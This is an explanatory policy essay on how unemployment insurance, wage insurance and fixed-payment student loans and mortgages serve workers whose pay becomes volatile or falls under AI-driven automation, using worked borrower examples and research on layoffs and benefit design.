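# Social insurance, student loans and mortgages for unpredictable incomes under rapid automation

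## Why unstable pay turns into missed payments

Social insurance consists of public programmes that collect contributions while people work and pay them when their earnings stop. In the United States, unemployment insurance, which temporarily replaces part of a lost wage, took its modern form in the 1930s, as did the long mortgage repaid in equal monthly instalments. Federal student loans came later, and their standard repayment plan also uses equal monthly instalments. These arrangements suit workers who earn about the same amount every month.

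Rapid automation could cause some people to lose their jobs and find only worse-paid ones. Others could keep their jobs but see their hours, and so their pay, vary more. Economists call changes in a person's pay from month to month or year to year earnings volatility. Either way, borrowers' loan payments would stay the same.

### One borrower, before and after

A lender works out the level monthly payment on a loan from the amount borrowed (P), the monthly interest rate (r) and the number of payments (n):

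payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The monthly payment on a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years at 7% a year is $1,996. On $40,000 of student debt over 15 years at the same rate, it is $360. Neither calculation uses the borrower's income.

Now suppose a single borrower has both debts and a salary of $84,000. The job disappears, and the best replacement pays $48,000.

| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
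| Gross monthly pay | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Mortgage payment | $1,996 | $1,996 |
| Student loan payment | $360 | $360 |
| Both payments as a share of gross pay | 34% | 59% |
| Left for tax and everything else | $4,644 | $1,644 |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe the average American. They also exclude property tax and home insurance, which would reduce the remaining money further. In this example, pay fell by 43%, but the money left after the two payments fell by 65%. For anyone with fixed debt payments, a drop in pay reduces the money left over by a larger percentage than it reduces pay.

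The right help for this borrower depends on how long the low pay lasts. The income loss may be transitory, meaning pay later recovers, or permanent, meaning it stays at the lower level. Suppose the lenders grant six months of forbearance, which lets the borrower pause payments now and owe the missed amounts later. The borrower skips $14,136 and, ignoring interest on it, repays it over the following two years at $589 a month. If pay has returned to $7,000, the regular payments plus the catch-up take 42% of it, which is tight but feasible. If pay is still $4,000, they take 74%, so the pause has made a permanent loss harder to manage.

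Savings work the same way. To bring the two payments back down to 34% of the new pay, the borrower would need about $1,010 a month from another source. Savings of $12,000 would cover that for a year, which is enough if a better job turns up in month eight. If none does, the borrower reaches month thirteen with the same payments and pay but no savings. A permanent loss of income calls for a smaller payment or higher pay for years. On the day of the layoff, neither the borrower nor the lender can be sure whether the loss is temporary or permanent.

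### How much American pay moves

Most of what economists knew about earnings volatility came from annual figures, which hide changes in pay within the year. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) examines monthly pay instead, using a payroll company's records and paychecks deposited in Chase bank customers' accounts. The payroll records run from 2010 to 2023 and cover 2 to 4 million workers at a time, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the team work.

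Workers' pay differed from the month before in about three quarters of months. The median change was 5%, and in a quarter of months pay changed by 17% or more. Pay rarely changed for the 40% of US workers on salaries, and when it did, it usually rose because of a bonus or commission. But for the 60% who earn an hourly wage, pay changed almost every month. Their median change was 9%, and in a quarter of months their pay changed by at least 21%.

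If the $48,000 job in the example is hourly, a 9% dip cuts that month's pay by $360, the same amount as the student loan payment. After a 21% dip, the two debt payments take 75% of the month's gross pay.

These numbers cover only people who stayed in the same job, so total volatility, which includes unemployment and job changes, is higher. But most of the monthly changes were temporary, which is partly why annual data missed them. According to standard theory, a temporary dip in pay should do little harm because a household can draw on savings to keep spending as before.

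Ganong and colleagues tested this by following workers who moved between employers. When people moved to firms where pay varied more, their spending varied more too, especially if they had little liquidity (cash or savings that a household can spend at once). Hourly workers were also more likely to quit jobs with volatile pay. The researchers used these two responses to estimate that a typical hourly worker would give up 4% to 11% of income for the stability of a typical salaried worker. On an income of $48,000, that is roughly $1,900 to $5,300 a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, but the two methods behind it are quite different and both give a substantial cost.

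Neither outcome is a missed payment. UChicago Harris, the public policy school where Ganong teaches, described the volatility as the difference between paying the rent on time and falling behind. The claim about rent is a modest inference from the spending results.

Student loans offer direct but messier evidence on who misses payments. For *With new student loan changes, borrowers fear unsustainable payments*, Grabenstein (2026) interviewed a retail worker and substitute teacher in Ohio who earned about $31,000 and owed just under $500 a month on student debt, or 19% of gross pay. This borrower defaulted on the student loans while keeping up with car and credit card bills. Nationally, about 16% of federal student borrowers in repayment were more than 90 days late, up from about 10% just before the pandemic. The increase should not be attributed to pay alone. Lesley Turner, an economist at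 the University of Chicago, told Grabenstein that confusing changes to the repayment plans were a major factor.

### How long the damage lasts after a mass layoff

Annual records are much better at catching large, lasting drops in pay. Using Social Security earnings records, *The Nature of Countercyclical Income Risk* (Guvenen, Ozkan and Song, 2014) found that large falls in annual earnings become more common in recessions and large rises less common, while the overall spread of earnings changes barely widens.

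Permanent earnings losses are easiest to see after mass layoffs, because when a firm cuts a large part of its staff at once, being laid off is weak evidence about any one worker's ability. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left distressed firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25% a year. Their earnings had begun to fall before the layoff, and the losses were large even for people who found new jobs at similar firms.

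Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving later years less weight. The total came to 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $84,000 a year, that is about $118,000 or $235,000.

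So the example borrower, with a 43% cut, is worse off than the average displaced worker in Pennsylvania. With a 25% loss, the borrower's new salary would have been $63,000 and the two payments would have taken 45% of it, which is still hard to live with. Both layoff studies cover workers with solid tenure, in decades when factory closures were common. It is unclear whether a software developer or claims adjuster laid off in 2026 would lose as much for as long.

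### What AI has done to jobs so far

The US job market looks sluggish in late 2026, but machines do not appear to be replacing people en masse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month of weak hiring provides little evidence about the cause.

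Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said on September 29 that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare anyway (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*). By November 12, Barr still saw "relatively little displacement" so far, along with some evidence that AI was raising demand and adding jobs (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

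That evidence deserves some weight, but the Reuters account gives no figure for the jobs added. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) points to one clear source of jobs, data centre construction, which needs engineers and construction workers who are already in short supply. Those jobs are of little immediate use to a displaced office worker with a mortgage in another state.

Layoff announcements are more alarming. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In its count, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of that month's total, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The eleven-month number was up 160% from a year earlier. Over the same months, announced cuts for all reasons fell 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*,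 2026).

There are good reasons to handle the AI count with care:

- It records plans and stated motives. An employer that hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to talk about AI, a habit that critics call "AI washing". In October Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not bear out the employers' explanations.
- It is lumpy. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, so October's was about 1,300 at most. Actual displacement is unlikely to move like that from one month to the next, while a few large announcements easily could.
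- It is small next to the workforce. The 142,393 cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand US payroll jobs.

But Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, consumer goods makers and insurers were now giving AI as a reason for job cuts, as well as technology companies. If that continues, AI-related cuts will reach a much wider range of workers and towns.

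The better evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In a February speech, Barr cited research showing that employment of young and early-career workers in exposed fields, such as software development and customer service, had fallen relative to other sectors, according to Fortune (2026). Grabenstein reported from New York Fed data that unemployment among recent graduates, which was trending down before 2020, has been rising steadily. None of this separates the effect of AI from a generally slow hiring market, but for someone with new student debt, the cause matters less than the effect. Barr also cited research finding that people who start out in a weak job market earn less for years, which looks like a permanent loss.

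Forecasts are much gloomier than the measurements. Brookings reported that chief executives of large companies privately expect significant AI-related layoffs in the next few years, and that 55% of business leaders and 68% of investors surveyed expect less entry-level hiring. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that disruption of "most existing jobs" is coming soon. More concretely, Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers know something about their own hiring plans, so their answers count for more than an outsider's guess, but they are still predictions. In November, Barr warned that if the changes come quickly, workers will find it hard to adjust and the dislocation could be large.

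### Why people cannot simply buy insurance against this

A worker worried about a pay cut might reasonably want to insure against one, as homeowners insure against fire. Private insurers have two long-standing reasons to be wary of offering such insurance.

One problem is moral hazard, the tendency of people insured against a loss to do less to avoid it. If a policy covered the example borrower's whole $3,000 monthly gap for as long as it lasted, moving from the $48,000 job to a $60,000 one would bring in no extra money, because each added dollar of pay would reduce the insurance payment by a dollar. An insurer can limit moral hazard by covering only part of the gap or by stopping after a year or two, but either remedy also leaves honest claimants with less cover. A lender that offers to cut payments whenever income falls faces the same difficulty. A longer job search is weak evidence of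 moral hazard by itself, since having money in the bank also lets people wait for a better job.

Monthly pay volatility may be easier to insure. Ganong and colleagues attributed around half of a typical worker's volatility to swings in the employer's total hours, and found little sign that childcare needs or unpaid leave explained much of it. Workers who do not control their hours are less able to cause the loss they are insured against. But employers do control those hours, and a scheme that topped up pay in short weeks could make careless scheduling cheaper for them.

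The other reason is adverse selection, meaning that the people most at risk are the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose a policy pays $10,000 to a worker who loses their job. Half the workers in a firm have a 2% chance of losing their jobs this year and half have a 20% chance. Workers have a fair idea which group they are in, but the insurer does not. To cover its expected payouts if everyone buys, the insurer has to charge each worker $1,100. The policy is worth only about $200 to the safer workers, perhaps a little more for peace of mind, so they don't buy it. The insurer is left with the riskier half and has to charge $2,000. Automation could make this problem worse, because employees may see which tasks their firm is handing to software well before any insurer does.

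Automation could also cause many people to lose income at the same time. Fire insurance works because most houses do not burn in the same year. If AI made one occupation redundant across the country, an insurer of that occupation would face most of its claims at once. A government can borrow to cover claims in a bad year, and it can deal with adverse selection by requiring everyone to join. Requiring everyone to join does not reduce moral hazard, so even public schemes usually replace only part of a lost wage and stop paying after a set time.

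## Unemployment insurance and who it leaves out

American unemployment insurance generally covers people only if an employer paid tax on their wages. Each state decides, within a federal framework, who qualifies, how much they get and for how long, so people who lose identical jobs in different states can receive very different help.

### What a laid-off worker receives

Suppose the example borrower, who has just lost the $84,000 job, lives in Florida. The state first checks earnings in a "base period", which is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. The borrower needs wages in at least two of those quarters and at least $3,400 in total, and passes easily. Florida then divides pay in the best quarter by 26, which gives half the average weekly wage:

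$21,000 ÷ 26 = $808 a week

But Florida caps the benefit at $275 a week, or about $1,190 a month, which replaces 17% of the borrower's old pay. The mortgage and student loan payments alone are $2,356 a month. Benefits currently stop after 12 weeks, by which time the borrower has received $3,300 and the payments on the two loans have totaled about $6,500.

Massachusetts also replaces about half of the old wage, but its cap is high enough for this borrower to collect the full $807 a week, or $3,500 a month. That covers both loans and leaves about $1,140 for everything else. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12 and Massachusetts goes up to 30, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from Equitable Growth, a think tank that favours expanding the system. Senator Coons's office (2025) said that new claims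 usually take weeks to process and that more than one in three claimants use up their benefits before finding a job.

Employers fund the regular benefits through a state payroll tax, and their rate rises when their former workers claim, a system called experience rating. In Florida the rate runs from 0.1% to 5.4% on the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, so an employer owes between $7 and $378 per worker a year. Even at the top rate, the tax on one job takes almost nine years to cover a $3,300 claim, and a firm already at that rate pays no extra tax for its next layoff. Below the top rate, employers have a reason to lay off fewer people, but also to contest claims.

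### Who gets little or nothing

In recent years, only a little over a quarter of unemployed Americans have received regular state unemployment benefits, according to the Labor Department. Some of the rest do not qualify, but many never apply. Equitable Growth cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, and 2026 data showing that claims did not rise with unemployment. Researchers blame confusing rules and difficult applications. Among people who do claim, the share of lost wages that benefits replace is 8.4% lower for Black workers than for white workers.

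New graduates are the clearest case of exclusion, because someone who has never had a job has no wages in the base period. Even a short first job may not be enough. A graduate who starts work in Florida on July 1, 2026 and loses the job in early January 2027 would get nothing after six months of work, because the base period ends in September 2026 and includes only one quarter of wages. This gap matters because the best evidence so far of harm from AI concerns people starting their careers.

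Self-employed people and platform workers, such as delivery drivers whom app companies class as independent contractors, usually have no employer paying the unemployment insurance tax. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed Americans at 16.5 million in 2025. It also counts 4.8 million part-time workers who want full-time jobs, some of whom earn too little to qualify. According to Senator Coons's office (2026), states may let claimants keep benefits while they start a business, but federal rules restrict who can take part.

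Unemployment insurance also does little for people who find worse-paid work or whose earnings fluctuate. The borrower's new $48,000 job pays $923 a week, 43% less than the old one, but the benefit stops because the job is full-time. Wage insurance, which covers part of that gap, is a separate programme. If the new employer cut the borrower's hours by a fifth, Florida would still pay nothing, because the remaining $738 a week is well above the $275 benefit.

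### The pandemic experiment

The United States has tried once to cover almost everyone. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for the self-employed, platform workers, people with too little work history to qualify for regular benefits, and people who could not work because of the virus. It ran until September 2021, though about half the states pulled out early. Recipients got at least half of their state's average benefit, plus the supplement that went to all claimants, which was $600 a week at first and $300 a week later.

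Weekly PUA claims peaked at about 15 million in August 2020, but that overstates the number of people claiming because it includes duplicates, back-dated weeks and fraudulent claims. Equitable Growth's figure that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88% may be too high for the same reason. Coverage clearly rose a great deal, but it remained very uneven, at 90% in California and 25% in Florida. More than 20% of Florida claimants ran out of benefits in 2020, compared with 6% nationally.

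PUA was badly run. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took more than five weeks on average to make a first payment. For most of 2020, applicants could certify their own eligibility without proving past earnings. The Labor Department later estimated that 35.9% of PUA spending was improper, a category that includes payments with missing paperwork as well as fraud. The Government Accountability Office estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. States hold quarterly wage records for employees but nothing similar for most contractors. A permanent programme could build those records in advance, which PUA had no time to do.

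The best test of how the extra programmes affected job search came in June 2021, when 22 states ended them and the others carried on. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2022) used bank records to compare people in the two groups of states who had been receiving benefits. The cut-off reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points, or roughly one more person in work for every eight who lost benefits. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by $14 and spending fell by $145. Some people had been putting off work, but most of those who lost benefits did not quickly replace the money with wages. The results cover only about two months of an unusual recovery, and a longer follow-up might show better results for the states that withdrew.

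### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

On October 23, 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a bill that would make parts of this experiment permanent. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored it, and the National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America endorsed it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

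The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would set minimum standards that every state has to meet by January 1, 2028. The benefit would be at least 75% of average weekly pay in the best quarter, up to the state's cap, and the cap could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If Florida's average wage is about $1,300 a week, the example borrower would do far better:

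| | Florida now | Florida under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit before the cap | $808 | $1,212 |
| Cap | $275 | $867 |
| Longest normal duration | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Most the borrower could collect | $3,300 | About $22,500 |

The bill would also require states to count the most recently completed quarter for anyone who fails the older test. The graduate laid off in January would then have wages in two quarters instead of one. States could no longer turn people away simply for seeking part-time work of at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours. Someone working a few shifts could keep part of the benefit, and the state would ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit when calculating the payment. These changes would not help the borrower who takes the $48,000 job, which pays more than $867 a week.

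The bill has a jobseeker's allowance for people who still don't qualify, such as platform workers. Wyden's earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), set the allowance at $250 a week for up to 26 weeks, fully funded by the federal government, although the 2026 terms may differ. Under the earlier terms, a graduate who has never worked could receive up to $6,500, almost twice what Florida now pays the borrower after years in a well-paid job.

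Under the U.S. Senate's 2025 text, recipients could do some work, but the allowance would fall by 75 cents for each dollar earned above a quarter of its value. A driver who makes $150 in a week would keep about $184 of the allowance, for a total of $334. When unemployment reaches 7.5%, people who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year could get a larger weekly allowance, up to 1.4% of that year's earnings. For a freelancer who made $50,000, the maximum would be $700 a week, or two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage if that is lower.

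The 2026 bill's main provision for AI is a programme called Transition Wages, which would support people who lose their jobs to technological change and retrain. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and cites a Roll Call account in which income support could last up to two years. The bill is unlikely to pass because Democrats lack a Senate majority and it would need Republican votes in committee. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a series of recent bills on AI and jobs, many of them about training.

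### Would the extra weeks arrive?

Regular benefits suit someone who will find similar work within a few months. In recessions that takes longer, and the Extended Benefits programme is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times instead, according to Equitable Growth. One trigger relies on the share of covered workers who are drawing benefits. A state that pays for only 12 weeks lowers that share, because people drop out of the count when their benefits run out.

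The 2025 text replaced this with a simpler scale based on the average unemployment rate over three months, in the state or nationally. It provides 13 extra weeks when the rate reaches 5.5%, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. If the national rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year, 13 extra weeks would become available everywhere. Blake describes the 2026 bill as allowing 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, compared with 26 now. The 2025 text allowed 52 on top of the regular 26, so either the sponsors trimmed the extension or the news reports left out the regular weeks.

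A scale like this would work well in an ordinary recession but could easily miss displacement by AI. With a labour force of about 170 million and unemployment at 4%, about 2.5 million more people would have to become unemployed for the rate to reach 5.5%. About 850,000 more would have to become unemployed within roughly a year to set off the half-point trigger.

If a quarter of the workers in an occupation of two million lost their jobs and could not find others, 500,000 more people would be unemployed. The national rate would rise by 0.3 points, so neither national trigger would fire. The rise would be smaller still if some of those workers took jobs at half the pay. A gradual loss over three years would be harder to detect, because the half-point trigger compares the current rate only with the past 12 months. State triggers would help if the losses were concentrated in particular states.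 In a state with four million workers and 4% unemployment, 60,000 more unemployed people would be enough to set off a state trigger.

Congress could write a trigger for each occupation instead. But the national household survey that produces the unemployment rate would include only several hundred people from an occupation of two million, so the monthly figures would jump around. Benefit claims might be a better source if states recorded occupations consistently and most unemployed people filed claims.

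### A special fund or a better general one

Transition Wages avoids the trigger problem by basing aid on why a person lost a job. Displacement insurance would go further by having companies that adopt AI pay premiums into a fund for workers whom AI displaces. Its appeal is that workers would get help even when the overall job market looked healthy, and that the firms gaining from automation would pay for it.

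It is difficult to prove that AI caused a layoff. Employers' stated reasons are already a poor guide, and companies would presumably stop blaming AI if doing so raised their premiums. The insurer would also have to decide whether to cover a translator whose employer never bought any AI but lost its customers to a rival that did. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, an October 2026 report from a think tank close to the labour movement, lists eligibility among the problems with a stand-alone AI programme, along with the need for Congress to keep renewing it. An earlier programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, closed to new applicants in 2022 after Congress let it lapse. Wyden's package avoids part of the difficulty of proving cause by proposing a separate tax on data centres to pay for worker assistance, which would raise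 money without linking particular layoffs to particular firms' use of AI.

Unions could run the insurance instead. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, funds historically tied to unions pay unemployment benefits to workers who choose to join. A union fund does not need to establish that AI caused a layoff, and its staff may know which jobs members can realistically move into. But voluntary membership brings back adverse selection. Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*, found that Swedes who bought the optional cover had more than twice the unemployment risk of those who did not, and attributed 25% to 30% of that link to riskier people choosing to buy and the rest to moral hazard. A more basic obstacle in the United States is that only about one worker in ten belongs to a union.

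The Economic Policy Institute would rather strengthen the existing system, with higher and longer benefits, wider eligibility and better data. This looks like the stronger option for the first months after a layoff. A laid-off worker needs the same money whether the cause was software, imports or poor management, and the states already have offices, tax collection and wage records. Low take-up would still need fixing, and workers who ended up in permanently worse jobs would still lose income for years after their benefits ended.

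### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

People take somewhat longer to find work when benefits last longer, which is the usual objection to extending them. Katz and Meyer (1990), in *The Impact of the Potential Duration of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment*, estimated that each extra week of available benefits lengthens the average spell by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. Missouri's abrupt cut of 16 weeks of benefits in 2011 was a cleaner test. Johnston and Mas (2018), in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, estimated the effect there at about 0.25 weeks out of work for each week of benefits. At these rates, raising Florida's limit from 12 weeks to 26 would keep the average claimant out of work for roughly two to three and a half weeks longer.

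Some of the extra time that people spend unemployed when they receive benefits is useful. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, attributed about 60% of the effect of benefits on how long people stay unemployed to liquidity (having cash to live on while they search) rather than moral hazard (having less incentive to find work). Research cited by Equitable Growth found that after North Carolina cut its benefits in 2013, workers ended up in jobs that paid less and suited them less well. Equitable Growth also cites a study of California records from 2000 to 2020, which found that benefits had little effect on whether people worked.

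Economists disagree more about the effect on the whole economy. Rothstein (2011), in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession*, estimated that the long benefit extensions during that recession raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, at least half of it because people kept looking for work instead of giving up. Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2015), in *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment*, compared neighbouring counties in different states and estimated that ending those extensions added 1.8 million jobs in 2014. Boone, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment*, made the same kind of comparison and found effects close to zero. The smaller estimates seem more plausible, partly because they fit better with what happened to individual claimants in Missouri and in 2021.

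Most of the people in these studies could still look for the kind of job they had lost. If an occupation is shrinking permanently, a year of benefits might pay for retraining that workers could not otherwise afford, or it might support them through a year of applying for jobs that no longer exist, while employers grow warier of the gap on their CVs. The existing estimates cannot show which would be more common.

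## Wage insurance for people re-employed at lower pay

Wage insurance would cover part of the $36,000 gap between the example borrower's old and new salaries for a limited time. The basic formula is:

payment = replacement share × (old wage − new wage)

Wage insurance pays nothing if the new wage is at least as high as the old one. Schemes also limit the amount, the number of months and who can claim, and these limits matter at least as much as the share of lost wages replaced.

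The United States ran a small scheme of this kind within Trade Adjustment Assistance, which mainly offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The scheme began as a pilot in 2002 and took its final form in 2009. According to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), it paid 50% of the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Claimants had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and that job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

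### What the borrower would have received

Suppose the borrower is 52 and lost the $84,000 job to imports. Half of the $36,000 gap is $18,000 a year, or $1,500 a month.

| Month in the new job | Wage insurance | Gross pay plus insurance | Share taken by the mortgage and student loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $1,500 | $5,500 | 43% |
| 7 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 47% |
| 8 onwards | $0 | $4,000 | 59% |

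The money runs out in the seventh month, before the two-year limit. The cap reduces the total payout for anyone whose pay drops by more than $10,000 a year, since half of a $10,000 annual loss adds up to $10,000 over two years. Without a cap, the borrower would collect $36,000, and the 43% share would last for two years.

Most recipients had much smaller losses. The average recipient collected about $5,600, and 85% never reached the cap. The salary limit was harsher because it cut people off completely. A borrower who found a job at $50,000 could collect $10,000, while one hired at $51,000 would get nothing.

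State agencies calculated the old wage from the hourly rate and hours in the last full week, excluding overtime and bonuses. They reviewed the new wage every month and adjusted the payment. Wage insurance therefore offered a little protection against volatile pay, but only to workers who had moved to a different employer, so someone whose existing employer cut their hours could not claim it.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

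The age rule allowed a good test. People aged 49 and 51 who lose their jobs at the same plant should be similar, but only the 51-year-olds could claim wage insurance straight away. Hyman and colleagues compared the two groups using Census employment records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and they draw some people out of work. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison at firms whose applications for trade assistance the Labor Department had rejected, where workers faced the change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

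Two years after losing their jobs, workers just over the age cutoff at approved firms were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be employed than those just under it. At rejected firms, workers just over the cutoff were 7.7 points less likely to be employed. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of eligibility for wage insurance at that point. The estimated effect ranged from 8 to 17 points during the first two years and faded to about zero by the end of the fourth.

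Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than workers just too young for the scheme, who earned $68,630. This 27% gain excludes the insurance payments. About two thirds of it came from spending more time in work. The average first spell without a job fell from about 18 months to 15.

About half of the estimated effect at two years comes from the correction for disability benefits, so the estimate relies heavily on a second comparison. Hyman and colleagues checked the correction at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules do not change. Employment at approved firms fell at that age by about as much as it had at rejected firms at age 50. The gains are smaller without the correction, but they do not disappear.

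The main estimate covers firms where the researchers expected many workers to claim, and the four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 when they loosened or tightened that restriction. Some of the early employment gain may also have arisen because younger colleagues were still in the training courses that trade assistance required. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia records, found better employment in the short run but suggested that wage insurance and training might lead to similar results in the long run.

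### Would it pay for itself elsewhere?

The 2024 study estimated the likely cost at $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration per eligible worker, including those who never claimed. The government gained $10,818 per eligible worker by paying less in unemployment benefits and collecting more in taxes, which by these estimates left it about $7,700 ahead.

Slightly more than half of the savings came from unemployment benefits, which workers covered by trade assistance could draw for far longer than other people. An ordinary claimant in Florida gets 12 weeks. If wage insurance shortened that person's time without work from 18 months to 15, the state would save nothing on benefits because they would have ended long before. Taxes alone would bring in somewhat less than $5,400 per worker, which would cover a cost of $3,119 but not the $10,000 that the example borrower would collect. A broader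 scheme could still break even if its payments were modest, but this evidence doesn't show that a generous one would.

The estimate also assumes that claimants do not take jobs from other people. That is reasonable for a scheme that covered fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants. But if AI displaced a large share of an occupation at once, some of the people who found work faster would be taking jobs that their former colleagues would otherwise have got.

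### Younger office workers

The workers at approved firms earned about $45,000 on average before their layoffs and had spent seven years with the same employer. Only 17% had finished college. Hyman and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect by education, or between areas with high and low unemployment. This is mildly encouraging for office workers, but the estimate is still for people aged about 50.

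Wage insurance could work better or worse for younger people than for older ones. Someone aged 30 has decades to benefit from learning a new trade, so might use the payments to start at the bottom of a growing industry. At 50, wage insurance did not affect whether people changed industry, although 63% did so within three years anyway. But retraining also tends to benefit the young more, so a scheme that led a 30-year-old to skip a useful course and take a poor job could do more harm than it would to someone close to retirement.

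New graduates have no old wage, so the formula gives them nothing. A formula based on a fixed benchmark could include them. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which helped people leave welfare in the 1990s, paid half the gap between a person's earnings and such a benchmark. Hyman and colleagues report that its effects on employment and earnings were very similar to those of the US scheme, and that it also paid for itself. But for graduates, a benchmark would subsidise everyone who starts on low pay, including the many who would have done so without AI.

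### Canada's disappointing trial

Canada tested wage insurance for displaced workers in the mid-1990s in the Earnings Supplement Project. Voyer (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, describes a trial with 8,144 people in five cities who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous work. The organisers randomly offered half of them the supplement and used the rest as a control group.

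The offer generously covered 75% of the gap between old and new pay, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week. But people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the two-year limit started when they received the offer. The formula also counted old pay only up to the maximum that Canadian unemployment insurance covered, so higher earners could get little or nothing.

Six in ten people who received the offer did not find a job in time. Only two in ten ever received a payment, and those who did collected 8,705 dollars on average. The offer raised full-time employment within the 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. It barely changed how much unemployment benefit people drew, so the government spent a net 1,340 dollars per person in the first 15 months. At that point, people with the offer were earning 4.6% less on average than the control group.

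The 26-week deadline for finding a new job probably explains much of the scheme's disappointing results. In the US scheme, more than 30% of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than that. The American pilot before 2009 had the same deadline and attracted few claimants. Germany's version required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did, even after researchers sent out information about it.

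The deadline may be only part of the explanation. In focus groups, displaced workers told the Canadian researchers that the supplement did not make them search harder or start sooner, but did make them consider entry-level jobs, in their own field or another. They also ruled out moving, which matters if the new jobs are elsewhere. The Canadian trial is the cleaner experiment of the two because it assigned people at random, and the better American numbers are not a reason to dismiss it.

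Voyer sees the supplement as a weak way to get people back to work quickly but a good way to compensate those who have taken a large pay cut. The two aims call for different designs. Offering the supplement from the first day of unemployment encourages a quick return, but it also pays many people who would have taken the same job anyway. Offering it only after six months targets people who are struggling to find work, but by then employers may offer them less.

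### Worse jobs and lower offers

Wage insurance makes lower-paid jobs more attractive, partly by design. The example borrower might have offers of $40,000 and $48,000. If the insurance covers half the gap between old and new pay, with no cap, the offers are worth $62,000 and $66,000 while it lasts. The difference between them shrinks from $8,000 to $4,000, so the borrower has less reason to hold out for the better one.

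A pay rise also reduces the insurance payment. At the tax rates that Hyman and colleagues assumed, a worker under this formula would lose about 67% of each extra dollar of pay to taxes and reduced payments combined. With Canada's 75% replacement share and the same taxes, this effective marginal rate would be about 87%.

Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people with wage insurance accepted lower wages, although economists expect them to. Their first new jobs paid about as much as those of people without it, lasted at least as long, and were with employers of similar size and age. This is probably because wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so going back three months earlier made up for being less choosy. Going back sooner would not help a software developer who could have found a good job by waiting, and the lower earnings in Canada suggest that some people do settle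 for too little.

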